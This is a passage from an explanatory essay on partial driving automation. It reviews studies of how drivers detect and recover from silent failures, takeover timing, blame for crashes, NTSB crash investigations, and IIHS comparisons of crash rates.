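The evidence from professionals is thin, which is a reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect occurs in complex work. But one null result on recovery cannot show that the effect is absent there.

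Wickens and colleagues replied after Jamieson and Skraaning published the nuclear study in full in 2019. Their best objection is that the automation, a computer system that guided operators through test procedures, never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and a working assistant might well help people deal with that. The equivalent in a car would be testing how drivers handle a burst tire while the steering assistance works normally, which would reveal little about what happens when the assistance fails.

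They have other reasonable objections. The measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

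Wickens and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' own reports that more automation left them further out of the loop. Such reports are useful, but when measured performance does not change, the measurement is better evidence. Wickens and colleagues conclude only that it remains open whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

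Even if Wickens and colleagues were proved right that drivers cope worse with a failure when the car does more of the driving, it would not follow that more reliable cars cause more crashes. Their finding would be a reason for concern about every Level 2 system, including one that fails often.

### How far the results carry over to drivers

The students in these experiments had practiced a flight simulation for only a few minutes. Their inexperience is probably not the main problem with applying the results to drivers, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experienced professionals as well. A driver using partial automation for the first time is also a beginner at supervising a car, however many years they have driven one.

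The difference in hazards is more of a problem. A driver sees a stopped truck through the windshield and has years of practice braking for one, whereas a participant has to remember to check a small pointer. This should make failures easier to catch in a car. But the pointer stays off center for ten seconds, while a driver at 70 mph may have only about three seconds to realize that the car is not going to brake.

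Fear of injury should also make real drivers more careful than students who can't be hurt. But the students know that a researcher is watching, and they usually know that the automation will fail. In the gauge experiments, the researchers told people that the automation was not completely reliable. A driver may read a similar warning in the owner's manual and then go a year without seeing the system fail.

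Some of these differences would tend to raise the percentages in a car and others would tend to lower them, so it would be unwise to apply any of the figures to driving. The general result is more likely to apply: people often miss rare failures of automation they are supposed to be supervising, especially when they have something else to do. Studies have found this with gauges and several kinds of display, and Mahr and colleagues found something similar with obstacles on a simulated highway.

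### Do misses grow faster than failures shrink?

None of these experiments shows that people miss more failures in total because failures have become rarer, and most could not have shown it. If people already miss 30% of failures, that share can grow by at most a factor of 3.3, to 100%. Any improvement in reliability larger than that must reduce the number of missed failures, even if people stop watching altogether. To test whether people could miss more failures in total after a tenfold improvement, researchers would need to start with people who miss fewer than one failure in ten.

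The 1992 experiment comes closest to testing this, though Parasuraman and colleagues did not design it for this comparison. People whose automation changed in reliability faced an average of 4.5 failures per block and, after the fourth block, missed fewer than 20% of them, or less than one per block. People whose automation had constant high reliability faced two per block. If they missed more than 45% of those, they missed more failures in total despite facing fewer than half as many. That is plausible given how poorly the constant-reliability group did.

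Rarity would not explain this, however, because people who faced seven failures per block at constant reliability did no better than those who faced two. The difference seems to come from reliability that changed often enough to keep people checking. A carmaker could not sensibly make a car less reliable at times to get the same effect, but the finding suggests that drivers might stay alert without frequent failures if something else gave them a reason to keep checking.

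Real drivers may be more likely than students to show the effect the strong claim needs. People who supervise a car that makes a mistake every few miles may catch nearly all of its mistakes, so the share they miss has room to grow a hundredfold. Koopman's example of the car that misses every other stop sign relies on this assumption. It is reasonable, but the experiments here provide little evidence about it, because their participants usually missed far too many failures from the start for the share to grow that much.

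A direct test would take a lot of driving. Suppose researchers wanted to compare cars that fail every 1,000 miles with cars that fail every 10,000. At 50 mph, a driver would wait an average of 20 hours for a failure in the first car and 200 hours in the second. Each driver can have only one first failure, so a study with 100 drivers in each group would need about 22,000 hours of driving to produce 200 first failures.

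## What happens in the seconds after an unannounced failure

Most researchers stage a failure on a test track or in a simulator and time the driver's response, because few can wait 200 hours for one to occur.

To recover, the driver has to notice the problem, understand that the car will not deal with it, get hands or feet into place, and steer or brake well enough. All of this must happen within the same few seconds, so a driver who spends two seconds wondering whether the car will brake has two seconds less to stop it.

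*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in China in October 2022. A car with a Level 2 system engaged took a highway exit ramp at 111 km/h (69 mph) without slowing down. Its steering control switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact, and the rest of the system switched off 0.65 seconds later. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before impact, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

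That driver responded about 1.65 seconds after the steering switched off, which is not unusually slow compared with drivers in simulator studies. But a car at that speed needs more than four seconds of hard braking to stop.

### The time available

The time to collision with a stationary obstacle is the distance to it divided by the car's speed. At 70 mph, or about 31 meters per second, a car 94 meters from a stopped truck is three seconds from hitting it.

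The driver has less time than that to start braking. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, which it would cover in v/2a seconds at its original speed. Braking therefore has to begin while the time to collision is at least v/2a, which is about 2.3 seconds at 70 mph with hard braking at 0.7 g. A driver three seconds from the truck has only 0.7 seconds to get the brakes on, though one who can swerve into an empty lane may be able to act later.

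For steering failures, the equivalent measure is the time to lane crossing, or how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody steered. If the steering stops working on a bend of radius R meters and the car goes straight, it reaches a lane line d meters to its side after about √(2Rd)/v seconds, where v is its speed in meters per second.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use British road-design standards to work out two examples of how soon a car leaves its lane after an unannounced failure. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 meters, the middle of a car traveling at 60 mph crosses the lane line after 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 meters, at 70 mph, this takes 2.7 seconds. The wheels of a car 1.8 meters wide would reach the line sooner, after about 1.1 seconds on the rural bend and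 1.9 seconds on the motorway.

A late warning helps the driver very little. Li and colleagues drove two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers into bends and toward stationary objects on a closed track. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test. In bends, the cars gave lane-departure warnings between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds before they left the lane, and the lane-keeping function switched off as the warning came on. The driver therefore had to take over the steering as soon as the car gave its first warning.

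At 60 km/h, neither car detected an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. Both detected a pedestrian standing along the road and gave a warning, but did not slow down. A driver could easily take the warning as a sign that the car was about to brake, because it shows that the car has detected the pedestrian.

### The time needed

Investigators reconstructing a crash usually assume that a surprised driver needs 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to respond by steering, a range that comes from manual driving. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that range also holds for drivers using partial automation.

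The researchers based their main scenario on drives with Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems, which had shown that a car can run wide in a tight bend. European rules limit such systems to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so on a bend with a radius of 190 meters they can hold the lane only up to about 86 km/h (53 mph).

In the simulator, 32 people traveled 8.7 km with a system that made no mistakes. Then the car entered a 190-meter bend too fast and drifted over the center line, with an oncoming car 140 meters away. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line. Drivers had no other task to distract them, and the oncoming car gave them a strong reason to react quickly.

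All 31 drivers who had the system on left their lane, and 29 of them had their hands off the wheel, resting on or between their knees. The only driver not using the system, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend by hand.

| Step, starting when the car crossed the center line | Average time |
|---|---|
| Until the first movement of the hands | 0.37 s |
| From that movement until steering began | 0.44 s |
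| From then until the wheel reached its largest angle | 0.65 s |
| Total | 1.46 s |

Paula and colleagues put the total at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 37 to 54 meters in that time. The range comes from adding the 90% confidence intervals for the three averages, so it describes the uncertainty about a typical driver, and many individual drivers will fall outside it.

If these times applied to the two British bends, an average driver who noticed the steering failure at once would still have a wheel over the line on the rural bend before finishing the correction. On the motorway bend, the same driver might just stay in lane.

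In the 31 lane departures, drivers waited until the car was visibly going wrong, so the departures don't show that people are too slow to supervise a car. Paula and colleagues started timing when a front tire reached the center line, because drivers said that was about when they felt they had to act. By then it was too late to stay in the lane, however quickly they moved. A driver who had judged the bend and the speed for themselves could have slowed down earlier. The drivers spent an average of 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane and got back about 0.8 seconds before they would have met the other car.

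Li and colleagues propose minimum times of 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering, but neither figure is a good measure of what drivers need. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when their two test drivers took over from a car that had missed an obstacle. The drivers had to wait until no more than two seconds remained, so this average partly reflects the test rules. For braking, Li and colleagues add 2.72 seconds, an average response time to takeover requests in earlier research. For steering, they add the 0.47 seconds of notice that one of the cars gave, which reflects how late the warning was rather than how much time a driver needs.

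### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

The most striking result in this research is that people can watch an obstacle and still drive into it, which slow hand movements can't explain. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, though the crash figures come from two of the experiments, with 76 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those two in detail and times each driver's actions from video.

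Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden, and followed another Volvo for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A safety driver in the back seat simulated a highly reliable automated system. Participants had to supervise it and intervene whenever necessary.

At the end, a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon lay in the participants' lane. They could first see it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead then hid it for several seconds before suddenly changing lanes, exposing it 60 meters away and leaving them about three seconds to respond. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

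Three seconds gives a driver more time to react at 70 km/h than at highway speed, because a slower car needs less distance to stop. By the formula above, a driver could take about 1.6 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

The researchers had given 16 drivers written instructions and 60 drivers classroom training. Both explained the driver's role and the system's limits, and listed objects in the lane among the situations in which drivers would have to intervene. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. Victor and colleagues found that these reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel.

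Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers expecting the car to act. In interviews and questionnaires after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected this, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. The researchers conclude that keeping drivers engaged depends on whether they understand that they must act, as well as on where they look.

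None of the 76 drivers drove the same course manually, so the experiments can't show how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. The result can't be explained by people who might have driven over the garbage bag on purpose, because 8 of the 30 drivers who met the balloon car hit it, almost the same share as the 13 of the 46 who met the bag and hit it. But a balloon on a test track isn't frightening, and more people might brake for a real stopped car.

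On the other hand, the drivers had covered at most 22 miles when the failure came, far fewer than most owners would have.

Despite this result, monitoring the road before a failure still seems to matter. Pipkorn and colleagues summarize a further analysis of the same drives, which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Nearly everyone was looking at the road in the last two seconds, but by then some had little understanding of what was ahead or how the car was likely to respond.

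### Waiting for the car to act

Pipkorn and colleagues recorded when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The typical driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, during or shortly after the first glimpse of it. Drivers who reported low trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle began to steer only 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those who reported high trust only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to 37 and 21 meters from the obstacle.

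Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All 21 reported high trust, but so did 25 drivers who avoided the obstacle. The 26 drivers who reported low trust and the four in between all avoided it.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. A driver who had just hit a car might explain the crash by saying "I trusted the system", while one who had just steered around it might remember having doubts. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust causes crashes. The timing of the steering is better evidence because it doesn't rely on drivers' memories, although the division into high and low trust still does.

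Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, nine crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could let go, and those under the rule did not steer earlier. This fits the simulator timings, in which Paula and colleagues' drivers took less than half a second to move their hands to the wheel. That time matters if moving the hands is what delays the driver, but here the drivers were waiting for the car to act, which they could do just as well while holding the wheel.

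Holding the wheel may still help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who is holding it might resist by reflex if the system suddenly steers the wrong way.

One explanation for why drivers wait to brake after an unannounced failure is based on how people judge an approaching object. As a car gets closer to an obstacle, the obstacle's image on the driver's retina grows faster and faster, an effect called looming. A person driving manually brakes in response to unexpected looming, but a person who thinks the car is about to brake expects some looming first, so they need to see more of it before they conclude that something is wrong.

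One experiment compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than the drivers using ordinary cruise control. Both groups had their feet off the accelerator, so the difference probably lies in what they expected the car to do.

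*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians walked toward the road, and oncoming cars signaled to turn across the driver's path. In half of these events the pedestrian or car stopped before entering that path, and in the other half the driver had to act to avoid a crash.

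Drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses generally looked at the hazards as early with the system on as when driving manually. The table shows when they first braked or steered, relative to the moment the situation became dangerous.

| Hazard | First action, manual | First action, Level 2 | Delay with Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
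| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 13 meters during a 0.97-second delay. The pedestrian from the left stepped out when the car was two seconds away, so the delay used up nearly half the remaining time. People driving manually were also more likely to slow or steer for pedestrians who turned out to stay off the road, while those using the system tended to wait to see what the pedestrian would do.

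Lee and colleagues had told all participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. They think the delay may have occurred because drivers expected it to respond anyway, or because they needed time to get their hands back to the wheel. Based on the 0.44 seconds in Paula and colleagues' simulator, hand movement could explain some of the delay but probably not all.

The experiment itself may have encouraged drivers to delay braking. The researchers asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any touch of the brake switched it off, so drivers who wanted to follow the instruction had a reason not to brake for a pedestrian who might stop. But owners who find it annoying to keep re-engaging a system have a similar reason, so the delay could well occur on real roads.

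### When drivers know that failures are coming

Drivers do much better when they expect the system to fail. In Louw and colleagues' simulator study, 30 people each experienced 12 silent failures at 70 mph and caught every one. The automation switched off with a tiny change in steering angle and a change in a dashboard symbol.

Each person made two drives. In one, they only had to watch the road and read words off electronic signs. In the other, they also had to find arrows on a touchscreen, trying to beat a score. They took over after an average of about 1.5 seconds without the touchscreen task and 2.2 seconds with it. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its conclusions make clear which is which.) The middle of the car strayed into another lane 15 times without the touchscreen task and 35 times with it.

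Because the same people made both drives, this is good evidence that less attention to the road makes recovery worse. It also shows why eventual detection is a poor measure of safety. A driver who takes over after the car has drifted into the next lane has detected the failure, but may already have hit someone.

Response time can also be a misleading measure of safety. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to respond on straight roads and 1.5 seconds on bends, where they could more easily see the car going off course. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on bends, because the car crossed the line sooner there.

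Victor and colleagues' drivers crashed much more often partly because they faced an obstacle, while Louw and colleagues' road had nothing to hit, but the drivers' expectations also differed. Louw and colleagues had told people to expect failures, which then came minutes apart, so when the steering drifted, nobody had to wonder whether the car would correct it. Victor and colleagues' drivers had seen half an hour of good driving from their Volvo, and it was still working normally when the obstacle appeared, so they had to work out that it would not avoid the obstacle.

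Drivers in Louw and colleagues' study responded faster with practice. On average, they took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of each kind in a drive and 1.6 seconds to the third.

### How a small delay becomes a large risk

Mole and colleagues tried to predict how often drivers would fail to recover in situations nobody had tested. They put 20 people in a simple simulator, where the car rounded a bend at 18 mph, and repeatedly made the automated steering drift off course. Some drifts would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and others were so slow that they barely mattered.

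Their model gives the average time to lane crossing that remains when the driver takes over:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the failure (in seconds)

With three seconds available, the average driver takes over after 1.6 seconds and has 1.4 seconds left. With five seconds available, the driver takes over after 2.9 seconds and has 2.1 left. Drivers therefore react 1.3 seconds later when they have two more seconds, but they still end up with a larger margin, which is reassuring when the car drifts slowly. Because reaction time varies with the time available, reaction times measured in one emergency don't transfer to another.

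Listening for certain letters and counting them reduced the margin by another 0.1 seconds, even though drivers could keep their eyes on the road. It also made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than it was without the task at the same distance from the edge. A mentally distracted driver may therefore respond both later and too gently.

About 61% of the variation in the predictions came from differences between responses by the same person, and about 35% from differences between people. Screening out slow drivers would leave most of the problem in place, because good drivers also respond slowly at times.

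Mole and colleagues used the model to simulate many drivers and counted a failure as unrecovered if the driver took over with less than half a second left. With two seconds available, the car left its lane in 1.3% of failures, or 4.4% when drivers were also doing the listening task. The researchers consider roughly one in 100 a lower bound for real driving, because their participants had practiced, had no traffic around them and knew what was coming.

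They then added a one-second delay, which is roughly how much slower people respond to their first takeover request. With this delay, more than 75% of failures on the two British bends ended with the car leaving its lane. On the motorway bend, the average driver in the model takes over with 1.3 seconds left and needs half a second to steer. That leaves 0.8 seconds to spare, which is less than the added delay.

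The break-even recovery rate for a system that fails every 10,000 miles is 98%. If every lane departure led to a crash, drivers who failed to recover from one failure in 100 would still meet that rate, but drivers who failed to recover from 75 in 100 would have a recovery rate of only 25%, far below it.

The prediction that drivers would not recover from 75% of failures is a warning about how sensitive recovery is to delay, not a measured result. Participants in the experiment left the road in only 0.25% of trials. The rural bend also gives drivers less time than any failure the experiment included, and the extra second comes from studies in which the car asked the driver to take over. The simulator had no motion or engine sound, and these cues could have helped drivers notice sooner. Whatever the exact percentages, an extra second uses up more than a third of the time on a bend that allows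 less than three seconds.

### Making the right response

Drivers can notice a failure quickly and still do the wrong thing. Paula and colleagues also tested phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. In their scenario, a truck was following close enough to make an unnecessary stop dangerous. The driver had to press the accelerator to cancel the braking.

Only seven of the 32 drivers overrode the system before the car came to a halt. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and the remaining nine didn't move their feet. Half of the drivers had read an information sheet, based on real manuals, that explained how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest.

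The car sounded a collision warning as it braked, so this failure was not silent. The warning may have made things worse by suggesting that there was something to brake for. The case does show that an alert is not much use to people who have never practiced the response it calls for. When the simulated car crossed the center line, by contrast, all 31 drivers steered, as years of ordinary driving had taught them to.

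### The driver agreed to supervise

Carmakers' terms of use require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over, so a driver who accepts them and then looks at a phone has broken an agreement. On this view, a missed failure is the driver's fault, and we can learn little about the system from it.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people online to read about a crash in which a partially automated car had driven well for a long time, met a situation it couldn't handle and alerted the driver to take over immediately. The driver was paying full attention in some versions and, in others, was choosing a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

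On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility an estimated 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognized that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift any blame to the manufacturer as a result. They blamed the driver about equally whether the driver's mind had wandered or the driver had chosen to do something else.

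Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because blame should not exceed a person's ability to prevent the outcome. Their argument is weak for the driver reading the news. People blame a drunk driver who could not have braked in time, because the driver chose to get drunk, and choosing to read at the wheel is similar. The argument is much stronger for the driver whose mind wandered, because nobody decides to daydream, and long supervision of a system that needs no help makes daydreaming more likely. It is stronger still for the drivers on the Swedish track who were looking straight at the obstacle.

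In the survey, each crash followed a takeover request, even if the request came late. A failure without warning gives the driver even less chance to avoid a crash, but we can't tell from the survey whether participants would have blamed the driver less in that case.

Courts may expect drivers to react faster than they can. According to Paula and colleagues, crash investigators have to assume an ideal, attentive driver and use reaction times from manual driving, usually 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Drivers in the study's simulator took 1.46 seconds on average, even though they were not distracted and had an oncoming car to avoid. By the usual standard, a driver who took that long would seem to have been careless. The researchers recommend that investigators allow more time when partial automation was on.

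Deciding who is to blame for a crash doesn't settle whether the system is safe. A failure that ends in a crash counts toward the non-recovery rate even if the driver was entirely at fault, because the formula measures how often people crash, regardless of fault. The Volvo drivers had agreed to supervise the system, after instruction that few car buyers receive, and more than a quarter of them still crashed.

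The agreement also covers only the person who made it. People in a stopped car ahead, or in the oncoming lane of a country road, never agreed to rely on the driver's reaction time.

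## What crash investigations and crash records show

If a car has saved enough data, investigators can trace a real failure from start to finish, including what the system missed, whether it warned the driver, where the driver was looking and how many seconds remained before the crash.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that a driver could see the stopped Honda from about 1,300 feet away. At 74.7 mph, the Ford covered that distance in about 12 seconds. To stop in time, the driver had to begin braking hard about 2.4 seconds before reaching the Honda. That left more than nine seconds to notice the car and realize it wasn't moving.

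The driver monitoring system alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station. The car displayed these directions on its center screen. He had to look at the road to clear the second alert, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in view. The system gave no further alert, so he probably looked up without realizing that the Honda was stationary.

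In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked mostly at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The NTSB's report gives his total time looking ahead as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitoring system gave no alert because a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts its five-second timer. It recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

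The NTSB attributes the driver's inattention to overreliance on BlueCruise. This is plausible, since he knew the system well and kept looking away after two alerts, but the evidence is indirect. He declined an NTSB interview, and people also look at navigation screens when driving manually. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which drivers without automation crashed more often after glances longer than 1.6 seconds. The investigation can't show whether this driver would have looked away less if he had been steering.

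Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. It was 3:16 a.m., and the Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

This car saved more sensor data. The radar and camera first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but the system's confidence was too low to trigger automatic braking. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. The data don't show whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late to help.

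The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone, and the NTSB found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at a phone in that position or at the road.

The stopped cars were in view for about five seconds at the Ford's speed. Hard braking had to begin about 2.3 seconds before impact, which left the driver 2.7 seconds to react. At 45 mph, she would have had more than six seconds to react. She may have had less than 2.7 seconds, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars and could have hidden them until then. The NTSB couldn't determine when it swerved, because the Ford's main BlueCruise module saved data from only the last two seconds before the crash.

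The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The agency lists alcohol, probable phone use, speeding and overreliance as interacting causes. A drunk driver who was using a phone might well have crashed without BlueCruise, perhaps sooner. The crash is good evidence of a silent failure and of incorrect monitoring of the driver's attention, but weak evidence that the car's reliability made the driver inattentive.

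### Earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. ITS Digest's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards as Causes* reports that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and could not do so. The car did not slow down, sound a collision warning or apply its emergency brakes.

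Automotive Fleet reports that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 of the 41 minutes before the crash. In those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds and showed him seven visual reminders to put them back.

The car was traveling at 74 mph. Using a similar car, NHTSA (2018) found that a driver could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet away and all of it from 961 feet. At 74 mph, those distances take about 13 and 9 seconds to cover. The driver had less time than this to recognize the danger, because the truck became a hazard only when it began to turn.

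Unlike the Fords, the Tesla had no record of where its driver was looking. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may still be watching the road. On the Swedish test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who could let go. The Williston driver did not respond, but we don't know whether he failed to see the truck or saw it and expected the car to brake. The NTSB also named the truck driver's failure to yield as part of the probable cause.

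In a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla Model 3 traveling at about 68 mph hit a truck that was crossing the highway. According to Truckinginfo, the driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. Ten seconds is too short for attention to drift through boredom, so if he trusted Autopilot too much, that trust came from earlier drives.

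He also had very little time to react. Security video described by the NTSB shows that the truck started to cross after another car passed in front of it about four seconds before the crash. At 68 mph, hard braking has to begin about 2.2 seconds before impact, so he had less than two seconds to see the truck move and brake. An attentive driver might have anticipated that the truck would pull out, but many people driving without automation would also have hit it.

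On March 23, 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot in Mountain View, California, struck a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a highway barrier. The car had steered itself out of its lane toward the barrier, which is a different failure from failing to detect a truck. The NTSB reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020), and now cites it, along with the Delray Beach crash, as evidence that drivers tend to rely too much on driver-assist systems.

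Five days before the Mountain View crash, a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber safety driver at the wheel to supervise it. The crash is relevant to how well people supervise automation, but it should not count toward the crash rate of consumer systems because drivers could not buy the prototype's system.

These cases, like the crashes in NHTSA's visibility inquiry, show that a system can fail without warning while the driver isn't paying attention, but they don't show how often this happens.

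### The Katy crash and the problem of attribution

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. Local authorities also said at first that a driver-assist feature was engaged, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

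Within days, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different explanation in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph.

The car's data support that explanation, although Tesla had an obvious interest in it. In the preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB says the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

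The driver was therefore right that he had switched FSD on, but the first reports were misleading about what caused the crash. On the evidence so far, the crash belongs with those from other causes (a in the formula), because a system failure did not cause the speed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is still unknown why the driver pressed the pedal. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, two weeks before the preliminary report came out.

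Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver-assistance systems were in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes. These figures are a reasonable guide to what the agency thought worth investigating, but they are not a count of deaths caused by the systems, since the Katy crash also qualifies for a special investigation.

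Crash records can also miss a driver-assist system's role in a crash. The police who investigated the two BlueCruise crashes needed Ford's help to confirm that the system was on, because only Ford could retrieve the data. If a driver dies or doesn't mention the system, a crash that followed a silent failure may be recorded as ordinary inattention.

### Crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars

Researchers have to compare similar cars with and without partial automation to find out whether it prevents more crashes than it causes. Cicchino (2024) did this at IIHS in *Convenience or safety system?*, using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino combined the carmakers' information on which cars had which features with police crash records from 17 states, and used odometer readings to estimate the cars' mileage.

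She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car rear-ended another vehicle or left its lane without the driver intending it. Her main analysis covered highways with entrance and exit ramps, where people use these systems most, and adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state and the model year.

Cars with partial automation also have other safety features, which can themselves lower crash rates. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking, for example, had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without it. Cicchino therefore compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only emergency braking or a feature that steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane.

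The table shows how much lower the crash rates were for Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |

On highways, cars with ProPILOT had a rate of these crashes about a quarter lower than cars without it. But the differences were at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT were responsible for the lower crash rates, the difference should have been smaller on slow roads. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of it.

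Better headlights could explain why Rogues with ProPILOT had lower crash rates. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of that age had headlights rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. On highways in the dark, Rogues with ProPILOT had a lane-departure crash rate 43% lower than those with lane-departure prevention alone. But other IIHS research found that headlights with the better rating reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they probably explain only part of the difference. They are also a poor explanation for the lower rate of rear-end crashes, since drivers can see the taillights of the vehicle ahead. People who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

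Another reason to doubt that ProPILOT caused the whole difference is that people use these systems so little. Cicchino did not know how often Rogue owners switched it on, but she cites a trial of Volvo's system in which drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for 20% of their highway miles and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, preventing every crash while it was on would cut the total by only 20%. If they used it for 40%, it would have to prevent about 65% of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it was on to produce a 26% reduction. ProPILOT could still have had a smaller benefit.

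The best objection to Cicchino's slow-road test is that she knew how far the cars had traveled but not on which roads. If ProPILOT owners did a larger share of their driving on highways than other Rogue owners did, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less, and the highway figures would understate the system's benefit. This could account for some of the pattern. But to explain the full 43% difference in rear-end crashes, their share of driving on slow roads would have to be 43% smaller than other owners' share, which would be a surprisingly large difference between people who own the same model.

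Cicchino could compare only lane-departure crashes for the BMW and Mini cars, because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking. The rate of these crashes on highways was 11% lower with partial automation than with lane-departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval runs from 32% lower to 17% higher.

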